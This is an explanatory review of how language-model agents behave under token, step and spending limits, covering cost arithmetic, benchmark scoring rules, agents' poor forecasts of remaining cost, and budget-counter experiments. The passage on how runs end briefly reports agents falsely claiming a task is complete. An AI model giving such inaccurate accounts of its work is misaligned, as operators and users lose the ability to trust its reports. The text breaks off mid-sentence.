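# How language-model agents behave as they approach token, step and spending limits

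## Limits on an agent's tokens, steps and spending

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, requests a tool such as a web search or terminal command, reads the result, and continues this way until it stops or something stops it. The model only writes text. The program around it, called the harness, sends each request to the model, runs the tools and tracks usage. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the end. Nothing in the loop guarantees that a run will end, so operators usually set a limit on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word), steps, time or money.

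As a limit approaches, some agents carry on unchanged, some rush or stop early, some report unfinished work as finished, and some hand over something usable. Operators can set a hard cap, at which the harness ends the run, or a softer limit, such as a budget stated to the model or a training penalty for exceeding the budget. Which approach harms results less when the budget is short depends partly on what the limit counts and on what happens to the work at the cut-off.

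### What a limit can count

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines a step as one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it. Models keep nothing between requests, so the harness normally resends the whole conversation at every step, with the latest reply and tool output added.

Limits attach to different parts of this loop. Inspect, the harness that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains for testing models, has settings for nearly all of them, and AISI's *Setting Limits* explains how each one counts. The main kinds are these:

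- Output tokens per response. This ceiling applies to a single reply and can fall in the middle of a sentence or a half-written tool call. It does not by itself end the run.
- Total tokens per run. Inspect by default adds up everything the model reads and writes. An evaluator can switch it to output only, or to a weighted mix such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output.
- The context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. It comes with the model. Harnesses get round it by compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary.
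- Steps, messages or tool calls. RepairAgent, a program-repair agent, stops at 40 iterations and the coding agent OpenHands at 100, according to *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025).
- Clock time. Inspect has a second clock that leaves out waiting, for a busy model server or for a person's approval. AISI advises setting both, because a run can last much longer than its working time.
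- Money, which the harness works out from token counts and a price list.

Limits on tokens, steps and spending can't stand in for one another, even roughly, because each request resends the history. For example, if a run starts with a 2,000-token prompt, and at each step the model writes 500 tokens and the tool returns 1,500, then request number k carries 2,000 × k tokens. The fiftieth request fills 100,000 tokens of context, but the provider bills for the input of all fifty requests, which is 2,000 × 50 × 51 / 2, or 2.55 million tokens.

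| Measure of the same 50-step run | Amount |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | 25,000 |
| Context filled at the last request | 100,000 |
| Input tokens billed | 2,550,000 |
| Input cost with no caching | $5.10 |
| Input cost if every resent token comes from the cache | about $0.50 |

The dollar figures use the sample prices that AISI's documentation lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5: $2.00 per million input tokens, $2.50 for writing to the provider's cache and $0.10 for reading from it. The cost of a real run falls between the two figures, because caches expire and any change to earlier text invalidates them.

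If the harness counts all input and output tokens, a cap of 500,000 would end this run at step 22, with only 44,000 tokens in context. If it counts only output, 95% of the cap would remain after step 50. Billed input grows with the square of the run's length, so doubling the token cap from 2.55 to 5.1 million extends the run only from 50 steps to about 70. Real costs are less regular. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), summarising earlier measurements on SWE-bench (a benchmark of real software issues with tests that check the fix), reports that input tokens drive the cost of a run and that costs on the same task vary up to 30-fold.

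That unpredictability is one reason some researchers avoid token budgets. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cap tool calls instead, because setting an accurate token budget in advance for a task of many steps is often impractical. They distinguish the budget, which is what the agent may use, from the cost, which is what it did use. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) set separate budgets for tool calls and output tokens. They update both after every step and treat the smaller remaining fraction as the budget left, so an agent with no tool calls left is out of budget even if it has plenty of tokens.

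A run can also exceed a hard spending cap. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write and update software tests, allows $3 a task but can measure spending only after each round of model calls, so the last round may put a run over the limit. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) avoids this by reserving money before each call, based on the call's declared input and output limits, then replacing the reservation with the confirmed charge. This leaves some money unused. Over 221 requests, the known charges came to about $0.12, but six requests never returned a confirmed charge, and counting their reservations put the upper bound on total spending at $0.36.

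### Enforced or advisory, told or untold

Whatever a limit's unit, the agent's behavior is also affected by whether the limit is enforced and whether the agent is told about it. A limit is enforced if the harness ends the run or response when the agent reaches it, and advisory if nothing happens. The agent is told about a limit through a budget signal, which is text in the run that gives its total, used or remaining budget.

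Some limits are enforced and known to the agent. For example, Ramp Labs, the research group of the finance-software company Ramp, gave a coding agent a budget of 50,000 tokens and put a running count in its prompt. Ramp Labs also warned the agent in the prompt that exceeding the budget would stop execution and fail the task, although an approval step could grant more tokens.

Liu and colleagues ran a plain search agent with an enforced limit of 100 calls for each tool, but they didn't tell the agent about the limit or show it a counter. In the comparison condition, the same kind of agent saw its used and remaining calls after every tool response. Comparing the two is a fairly clean test of how telling an agent its budget affects its behavior.

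Some limits are known to the agent but only advisory. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of program repair on 200 SWE-bench tasks, gave agents in one condition a budget of points as a guideline and reported their results whether or not they kept to it. Anthropic's task budgets, which are token allowances shown to the model as a countdown, are also advisory.

The word "advisory" fits the remaining combination only loosely, because the agent is never told about the limit. *TestEvo-Bench* applied limits of $1 and $0.50 after its $3 runs were over, counting every run that had cost more as a failure. The agents did not know about these lower limits, which had not stopped any run. Spending limits of this kind may well be the most common in research. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) remark in *BAGEN*, a study of whether agents can foresee their own costs, that agent cost today "is mostly measured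 only after execution". Such a limit can show how much a task tends to use, but not how an agent copes with scarcity, because the agent never faced any.

### How a run ends

An agent working under a limit may solve the task and stop in time, or the harness may cut it off mid-action, with a file half edited or a test still running. The agent may also stop early and report either that the work is incomplete or that it is done when a check shows otherwise. The second kind of report is a false completion claim, which can happen even with plenty of budget left. A run may also end with a partial result, which is unfinished work that is still useful to the person who asked for it, such as a bug traced to the right function but not yet fixed.

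These endings overlap a little, since a run that the harness cuts off can leave a partial result by accident. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also describes an odder ending. In the study, agents in simulated houses had to complete small tasks, such as switching on a lamp, and then report on the state of the task. Some agents switched on the lamp, did not recognise that they had finished, and kept wandering until they ran out of steps.

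The harness's record may not distinguish these endings. Joshi's list includes a normal finish, a person pressing Stop, the step limit, a spending cap, an output cap, a safety stop and a final failure. Joshi argues that a harness should record exactly one reason for each run's ending, because otherwise finished and failed runs look the same afterwards. Joshi's own harness did not fully achieve this. When a reply's stream closed with no stop reason, the harness stored the fragment as a complete answer. Counts of cut-off runs based on logs include errors of this kind.

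Research on budgets often uses two measures, success within budget and compliance. Success within budget is the share of runs that solve the task without exceeding the limit. Liu and colleagues treat it as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the aim is to choose the agent design that maximises the expected share of correct answers, subject to cᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every tool i and question x. Here cᵢ(x) is the number of calls the agent makes to tool i on question x, and bᵢ is the number it may make. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent stops by itself within the stated budget, whether or not it has solved the task.

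Suppose an agent makes ten runs under a hard cap. Three solve the task and stop. Four stop in time with the task unsolved, two of them admitting it and two claiming success. The harness cuts off the last three, one of which had already fixed the bug and was rerunning the tests. Compliance is 7 out of 10. Success within budget is 4 out of 10 if the harness submits the work as it stands at the cut-off, and 3 out of 10 if it discards it. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would score 10 out of 10 for compliance and 0 out of 10 for success.

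### What a cut-off run scores

What counts as failure depends partly on the scoring rule, and many benchmarks are strict. Lin and colleagues truncate any run that exceeds its cap and count it as failed; their caps include 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle and 160 turns for SWE-bench. Chen and colleagues give zero to an agent that achieved the goal but did not report it before running out of steps. Two of their models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state in almost the same share of episodes (40.4% and 39.9%), but scored 37.1% and 17.4% when a correct report was also required. InternVL3.5-38B was one of the models that often ran out of steps without reporting. Inspect is more lenient in principle because it scores whatever output exists when a run reaches its limit, but AISI's documentation says the result is nearly always "incorrect".

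The strict rule can make a tight budget seem to hurt performance a lot. When *TestEvo-Bench* lowered its spending cutoff from $3 to $1, the success rate of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent, here running Claude Opus 4.7) at writing new tests fell from 70.6% to 44.2%. For SWE-agent, a coding harness from Princeton, with the same model, it fell from 59.5% to 18.8%. These drops are best read as the combined effect of a cap the agent doesn't know about and a rule that discards everything in progress. Some of those runs may have had a working answer at 90 cents and then passed $1 while checking it. An agent that knew it had $1 might also have approached the task differently.

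SWE-agent is the best-documented case of the other rule. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, set a limit of $4 per task, and when a run went over, the harness submitted the existing edits automatically. *SWE-smith* (2025) confirms that SWE-agent still tries to extract a submission after a step or cost limit. Yang and colleagues published counts for the full SWE-bench test set, leaving out here two runs that ended on malformed replies:

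| Model | How the run ended | Runs | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Agent submitted | 1,589 | 266 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Harness submitted at the cap | 630 | 20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Cap reached with no edits | 48 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Agent submitted | 882 | 206 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Harness submitted at the cap | 1,048 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Cap reached with no edits | 73 | 0 |

With either model, about one automatic submission in thirty resolved the issue, compared with 17% and 23% of runs in which the agent itself submitted. These percentages come from the counts above; the paper's text gives 14.3% for GPT-4 Turbo's own submissions, which doesn't match its table. Still, the automatic submissions needed no further model calls, and they produced 20 of GPT-4 Turbo's 286 successes and 35 of Claude 3 Opus's 241. Scoring every cut-off run as zero would have removed about a seventh of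 the successes of Claude 3 Opus, which hit the cap more often.

SWE-bench gives no credit for a partial fix, so the other submissions may have had some value despite the low rate. *SWE-smith* gives a little more detail by sorting cut-off runs by how far they got, based on whether the agent had changed any source file, run tests, or edited every file that the correct fix changes.

Yang and colleagues also found that successful runs ended early, at a median of $1.21 and 12 steps, while failed runs averaged $2.52 and 21 steps. They suspected that a larger budget would add little, which was a reasonable conclusion about 2024 models but no longer holds. In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software-engineering benchmarks by about 25%. The institute had earlier allowed 2.5 million tokens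 per task in its cyber tests. The 50-step run above would use up that allowance at its last step if resent input counts. The tokens an agent needs rise with the time a task would take a skilled person, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and a score of zero may mean only that the budget was too small. On a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model it tested succeeded with less than 30 million tokens.

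## How well agents estimate what a task will still cost

An agent that knows its limit can't ration what it has left without some idea of how much the rest of the task will take. A coding agent with 40,000 tokens left should work differently if the fix needs 10,000 than if it needs 100,000. In the second case, it would help most by saying early that it will run out. Several 2026 studies found that agents estimate their remaining needs poorly and usually underestimate how many tokens they still need.

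### Asking for an estimate after every turn

BAGEN is the most detailed of these studies. Lin and colleagues first recorded a model attempting a task with no budget constraint. They then showed the same model the recording up to the end of each turn, with a summary of the tokens spent so far. Each time, the model had to give a lower and upper bound on the tokens it still needed, or answer "impossible" if it thought the task could no longer succeed within the cap. A run of T turns gives T − 1 estimates, because nothing remains to predict after the last turn.

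The researchers kept estimating separate from working because an agent that paused after every turn to forecast its token use would use up part of its token budget on the forecasts.

For runs that succeed, the score for an interval [L, H] is its coverage times its tightness, where R is the number of tokens the run actually went on to use:

score = 1 × max(0, 1 − (H − L) / R) if R lies between L and H, and 0 otherwise.

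Suppose 1,000 tokens actually remained. The interval [800, 1,200] contains that figure and is 400 wide, so it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The interval [500, 900] is just as wide but misses the figure, so it scores 0. The interval [0, 2,000] contains the figure but is too wide, so it also scores 0, as does an answer of "impossible" on a run that went on to succeed. Because the formula divides the width by the number of tokens remaining, an interval must be narrower to get the same score later in a run. An interval 400 tokens wide scores 0 when only 400 tokens are left.

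Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on four tasks. Each model made 128 runs on each of three tasks: Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle, capped at 2,500 tokens), Search-R1 (answering questions by searching, capped at 3,500 tokens) and Warehouse (a simulated supply business). Each also made 64 runs on SWE-bench. The runs produced about 2,200 to 3,900 estimates per model.

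The token caps are tiny for working agents. The 50-step run in the previous section added 2,000 tokens at every step, so it would have passed the Sokoban cap during its second step. The models also ran with reasoning off or set low, and on Search-R1 the two Claude models finished in fewer than two turns on average, which left little to forecast. SWE-bench, where runs averaged 12 to 63 turns, is the closest of the four to ordinary use.

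### Optimistic estimates and late alarms

In all twenty combinations of model and task, intervals that missed the true value were more often too low than too high. The Claude models came closest to balance, and Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic. Within a task, weaker models tended to be more optimistic, which Lin and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. But this may be partly because weaker models take more turns to do the same work (Qwen3-235B averaged 63 turns on SWE-bench and Opus 4.7 averaged 12), so their estimates would fall further short even if every model guessed the same plausible number.

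The models that solved the most tasks weren't reliably the best at forecasting. On SWE-bench, a different model led on each of the three measures. The feasibility score averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model on SWE-bench | Issues solved | Feasibility score | Intervals containing the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 51.1% | 30.3% |
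| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 58.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 35.1% | 6.5% |

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, but they say in one place that estimation here means interval accuracy and in another that it means feasibility. Even a weak link may depend on one model. Their published results for the fifteen combinations with a success rate (Warehouse has none) give a correlation of about 0.44 between success and interval accuracy, but it drops to roughly zero without Qwen3-235B, which was poor at both.

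The agents' estimates changed as they saw more of the run, but did not reliably improve. Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban rose from 40% on the first turn to 62% over all turns, while Qwen's on SWE-bench fell from 48% to 35%.

On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions shifted sharply only in the last fifth, when an agent has little budget left to try another approach or write up what it found. Token use on unsolved tasks fits this pattern. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SWE-bench issues that all eight of its models solved with issues that none did. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved ones. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2, which kept exploring and rereading files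 without making progress.

Lin and colleagues also tried to train the skill, using a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) and an easier, one-box version of Sokoban. Supervised fine-tuning on 794 examples raised the model's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. The starting figure exaggerates the gain, because half the test cases were feasible and random guessing would have scored 50%. The untrained model probably had trouble with the answer format as well as the question.

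Intervals improved less. At first, 10.5% of them contained the true number of tokens, rising to 47% after fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). One version learned to answer with a margin of 1,000 tokens on either side and reached 97%, but such an interval spans most of a 2,500-token budget and gives little information. On Sokoban, training didn't produce intervals that were both narrow and usually right. Models trained on one task also kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

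### Money, time and storage

Lin and colleagues call tokens an internal budget because the model uses them for its own reasoning and actions. They built Warehouse to test external budgets, which cover what those actions commit in the outside world, such as money, stock or time.

The agent in Warehouse runs an electronics supplier that starts with $500,000 and no stock. It orders goods from factories, ships them to its warehouse and fills weekly orders from five retailers. The demand figures come from a real US distributor. The agent has to stay within three budgets: total spending, weeks, and storage measured in item-weeks (storing 1,000 units for three weeks uses 3,000). The budgets affect each other. More stock can increase sales but also fills the warehouse, and borrowing provides cash now but has to be repaid later.

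Delays make these costs hard to estimate from past spending. The supplier pays a factory 30% when it places an order and 70% when the goods are ready, and the goods may not bring in revenue until four to six turns after the order. The game lasts 11 turns, according to the study's appendix. An agent can therefore have committed a lot of money that doesn't yet appear in its spending total. Token costs are also partly delayed, because earlier text is sent again in later calls, but they involve no suppliers, debts or deliveries.

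As a baseline, Lin and colleagues used linear extrapolation, which assumes that spending continues at its average rate so far:

remaining cost = (spent so far / turns completed) × total turns − spent so far.

The rule assumes that spending continues at its average rate so far, so a supplier that has spent $400,000 after 4 of 11 turns would spend another $700,000. For storage, the models' estimates were more accurate than the rule's in most comparisons, especially early in the run. This makes sense because the warehouse starts empty and goods take weeks to arrive, so early storage use is a poor guide to later use. For money, the rule often did about as well as the models.

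The models also had a hint that the extrapolation rule lacked. Warehouse has no natural pass mark, so Lin and colleagues set a cash target and budgets for each finished run, such that half the runs met them and half missed. For the runs that met them, the time budget was the run's actual length, and the spending and storage budgets were no more than 20% above actual use. In those runs, a model could calculate the remaining weeks exactly by subtracting the weeks elapsed from the time budget, and could make a fair guess at the remaining spending and storage. This may partly explain the models' success on storage, so Warehouse is weaker evidence of foresight than the comparison suggests.

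### Token and time estimates in other studies

Bai and colleagues asked agents to estimate their token use before starting work. The agents could inspect the code and run commands, but had to return a forecast instead of a fix. Across 500 SWE-bench issues, the best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens, for which forecasts hardly rose even when actual use reached the millions. This agrees with BAGEN, but three researchers worked on both studies, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

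Forecasts can also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on the task itself, while Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much and GPT-5.2 less than 6% as much. Variation between runs also limits how accurate any forecast could be. When the same model tried the same issue four times, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest.

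*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that helps explain why input tokens are so hard to predict. If one stretch of a run adds g tokens to the conversation and n more calls to the model follow, resending those tokens uses an extra n × g tokens. A 10,000-token test log adds another 200,000 tokens if 20 calls remain and 600,000 if 60 do. An agent has to guess both how many calls are left and how much text each will add, and errors in the two guesses multiply.

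Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for intervals that should contain a task's true cost 90% of the time. The agents were overconfident. Their intervals contained the true cost 52.7% of the time at the start of a task and 77.0% of the time when they updated them during the run. A small statistical model trained on records of earlier runs reached 82.0% and 91.2%, partly by giving wider intervals. It used simple signals such as the length of the last request, the number of items left in the agent's plan and the number of recent calls without progress.

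On SWE-bench with GPT-5.4, this outside predictor's estimates during the run were off by 80,000 tokens on average, compared with 126,000 for the agent's own. At the start, the errors were closer (144,000 and 152,000), which suggests that most of the useful information appears only after work begins. The predictor needs records from similar tasks. On a new type of task with no examples, its errors during the run were 1.47 times the agent's, and with 20 example tasks they fell to 0.85 times.

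Agents' estimates of clock time err in the opposite direction and tend to be too long. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5 typically overestimated the time for a single reply by a factor of six, while two smaller open models tended to underestimate it. On six multi-step agent tasks, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) repeated the test with newer agents on 222 tasks. Forecasts were too long for 83% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% with GPT-6 Astra and 63% with Claude Fable 5.1, and were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

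Garikaparthi's explanation is that models are trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people and can't measure their own speed. This might also explain why the bias reverses for tokens, since people don't work in tokens and have written little about how many a task takes. That is a guess, because neither study tested token forecasts. An operator who adds a margin to an agent's token estimate should probably cut its time estimate.

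An agent can keep to a time limit without forecasting well, at least with a clock. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told GPT-6 Astra how long to work, its running time was typically off by a factor of 1.18, while its forecasts of its running time were off by a factor of 2.9. It could check the time as it worked, and in some runs it waited idly until the time was up.

### Stopping a run that looks likely to fail

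Even a rough forecast may be good enough for deciding when to stop a failing run. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each recorded run the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Savings this large seem at odds with alarms that come only in the last fifth of the budget. One reason is that the rule acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have changed its mind a turn later. Another is that the averages include Warehouse, where the alarms came early and were often wrong:

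| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | False "impossible" verdicts, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 of 1,677 estimates |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 of 2,843 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 of 2,560 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 of 6,399 |

These totals appear to include estimates made on failed runs, where a false alarm can't happen. On the half of the Warehouse runs that met their targets, about one verdict in six was a false alarm. The SWE-bench row is more encouraging because the rule stopped no successful runs, but it stopped only 5 to 12 failed runs per model. The savings also leave out the tokens needed to ask the question, which would require resending the history every turn in a live run.

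Other researchers train a separate predictor to monitor the run instead of relying on the agent's own estimate. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a predictor for software tasks that stops runs likely to fail and restarts them, keeping the edits made so far. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens. This is a stricter measure than BAGEN's, which is a share of the tokens in failed runs only. With one model, the predictor saved 20.4%, while a rule based only on the run's length so far saved 11.4%, more than half as much.

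A model's internal activations may show signs of failure well before its output does. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict failure from these activations, starting with the first round of interaction. Ending runs based on these predictions cut generated tokens by up to 60.2% in a text-based crafting game and 54.9% in a simulated shop, at a setting meant to preserve 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. The models in BAGEN mostly warned of failure near the end of a run, though they were tested on different tasks.

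An early prediction like this might reflect only that the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this problem and examines how much of a predictor's accuracy remains when it has to distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task by the same model. Knowing that the task is hard may be enough for an operator deciding whether to give up, but not for one deciding whether to try again, because a second attempt helps only if something went wrong in this particular run.

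Savings also depend on whether runs that are likely to succeed are stopped along with those likely to fail. The predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) ends a run when its confidence in either outcome is at least 90%. This saved 20% of the steps on one benchmark and 16% on another, with 84% and 90% of the early predictions correct, respectively. Ending a run because it will probably succeed makes sense when the aim is to measure the agent, but not when someone needs the work finished.

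Ouyang and colleagues compared a forecast-based limit with a fixed cap by replaying 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs on SWE-bench under seven budgets. The forecast-based limit used their predictor's updated forecasts to decide when to stop a run. It let as many runs end on their own as the fixed cap did, and used 21.3% fewer tokens on average. This is the best evidence here that a limit which responds to the state of the run wastes less than one set in advance. However, they didn't check whether the completed runs had fixed the issue, and they didn't count usable work in the runs that were stopped.

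## What changes when an agent is told its remaining budget

Agents tend to underestimate how much more budget a task will need, but the harness can at least show them how much is left. Three experiments added a budget signal to the prompt and reached different results. Liu and colleagues found that agents with a counter got more answers right under the same limit. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found that small models that were told their budget mostly waited until the last permitted action to answer. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, a company report, describes coding agents that worked the same way with or without a counter.

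### Budget Tracker

The counter that Liu and colleagues showed their search agents, called Budget Tracker, is a short block of text with separate counts for search queries and web pages. The opening prompt also gives advice for four levels of remaining budget:

| Budget remaining | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Search broadly, with 3 to 5 varied queries at once and up to 2 or 3 pages |
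| 30% to 70% | Use 2 or 3 refined queries and open 1 or 2 pages that fill gaps |
| 10% to 30% | Use one focused query and at most one page, to check a single fact or settle the answer |
| Under 10% | Make one last cheap call only if essential, and otherwise answer or return "None" |

The experiment gave the agents a search strategy along with the budget counter and tested the two together, so it can't show how much the counter contributes by itself.

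Without the tracker, an agent cannot adapt to its limit, and raising the limit barely changed its behavior. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.24 with a limit of 100. The small difference is to be expected, since 9% of runs hit the lower limit. With the limit of 100, the agent left about 86 searches unused on average, even though it got only 12.6% of the questions right. Liu and colleagues explain that such agents stop when they have a plausible answer or decide they are stuck, without knowing how much budget they have left.

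The tracker improved accuracy in all nine comparisons, each averaged over three runs with a limit of 100 per tool:

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

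The gains are small, between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. For a single run, the number of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1 point on BrowseComp and nearly 3 points on the other two sets, which have 289 and 200 questions. Averaging three runs and using the same questions in both conditions reduces the uncertainty, but the individual gains on the smaller sets are still weak evidence. All nine results are gains, which is stronger evidence, although they are not independent because the models answered the same questions.

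Liu and colleagues put more weight on a comparison between different limits, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| Condition | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

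With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as an agent with no tracker and a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. But when both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker cost more (6.8¢ against 5.2¢). It searched slightly more and opened nearly twice as many pages. The tracker seems to help by getting the agent to use more of its allowance and read more pages in full instead of relying on search snippets.

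### The same tracker in customer service and coding

Liu and colleagues also tried the tracker on 114 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a customer and uses a shop's tools. With a shared limit of 10 tool calls, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average success rate from 47.8% to 55.5%, and the agent made fewer calls (5.38, down from 6.29).

With a limit of 50, success was still higher with the tracker, at 63.2% compared with 59.0%, even though the limit almost certainly wasn't restricting the agents. Agents without the tracker averaged 6.59 calls and had identical results at limits of 30 and 50. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the advice, or from a regular reminder to use tools well, and have little to do with scarcity.

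The largest gain was in coding. The researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. They used mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness that lets the agent act only through terminal commands, and adapted the tracker's wording accordingly.

| Condition | Limit on calls | Issues resolved | Calls used | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.50¢ |
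| No tracker | 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.40¢ |
| No tracker | 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.59¢ |
| Tracker | 50 | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.88¢ |
| Tracker | 70 | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.31¢ |

At a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised success by 18.6 points without increasing the number of calls. Allowing ten more calls without the tracker raised it by 16.4 points. Runs without the tracker used an average of 46 of their 50 calls, which suggests that many hit the limit and that many of those needed only a few more calls to finish. Agents that could see how many calls remained probably submitted their fixes in time. This is an inference, since the published results don't show how the runs ended, but it would explain why success rose so much while spending stayed the same.

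If this is right, the agent could have handed in much of the work that an operator loses to a hard cap on a coding task. Showing the agent the counter recovers some of that work without raising the cap.

### Getting an agent to use the rest

A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it well. Liu and colleagues tried responding to each answer an agent proposed with a message that began "Wait, you still have remaining tool budget" and told the agent to consult more sources before concluding. They adapted this from a technique for making a single model reason longer. The harness kept sending the message until the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row.

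Agents without the tracker improved at first and then levelled off, because they concluded that no more searching was needed. Agents with the tracker did better at the same budgets and kept improving for longer. Both groups received the "Wait" message, which indicated that some budget remained. The tracker added the amount and advice on using it.

The researchers then built BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), which ties planning and checking to the counter. It works as follows:

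1. The agent separates the broad clues in a question, which can produce candidate answers, from the narrow ones, which are better for checking candidates. It keeps a branching checklist of steps and records what each one cost.
2. When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks it against every clue, marking each as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
3. The checker then chooses between accepting the answer, continuing along the same path and starting on a new one. It recommends a new path if the current plan has a basic flaw or the remaining budget is too small to repair it.
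4. Before a new attempt, BATS replaces the history with a summary of what the agent tried and learned. The new attempt gets whatever budget remains.
5. BATS makes further attempts even after accepting an answer. Once any tool's budget runs out, a model picks the best of the accepted answers, or BATS returns the last candidate if the checker accepted none.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp to 24.6%, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent and 14.6% with the tracker alone. Per question, it averaged 87 searches and nearly 14 page visits and cost about $1.10, roughly eleven times as much as the plain agent. So the gain in accuracy partly reflects higher spending.

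A version that stops at the first accepted answer scored 18.7%. It scored 17.0% without the planning step, 15.4% without the checker, and 14.6% without either, the same as the tracker alone. Continuing to search after the first accepted answer added the other six points.

The comparison with repeated plain runs is fairer, because the repeated runs also use up the budget. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate than a majority vote over plain runs at every budget tested. On the Chinese questions, the version of BATS that stops early passed 37% accuracy at about $0.23 per question, while the majority vote cost more than $0.50 for a similar result. BATS seems to use a given budget better, but these results are more informative about its checking and restarting than about the effect of a budget counter alone.

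Agents told their budget don't always benefit from a larger one. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Search Agents*, gave a search agent running Qwen3.8-Flash between 10 and 50 decisions per question and told it its budget. Across 128 questions, its success rate stayed between 31% and 39% and was highest with 10 decisions. The text in its final request to the model grew from about 32,000 tokens to 142,000. A second agent could also write small programs to filter and reprocess what it had found. It scored slightly lower than the first with 10 decisions, but 12 to 13 percentage points higher with 30 to 50. Both agents were told their budget, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of telling them. The results do suggest that an agent also needs a productive way to use extra steps.

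### A search tool that has stopped working

An agent that knows how many actions remain might stop when further searching looks pointless, or it might continue until the last action. Both behaviors can produce the same success rate, so Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish them.

Their agents answered questions that require combining two facts from Wikipedia. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. The agent could take at most eight actions, each of which was a search, a keyword lookup in the current article or a submitted answer. The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. They averaged success over six situations: the tool works throughout, fails throughout, recovers after one, two or three failures, or fails from the third result on. An agent does badly if it always gives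 up before the tool can recover, but it wastes its budget if it never gives up on a tool that stays broken.

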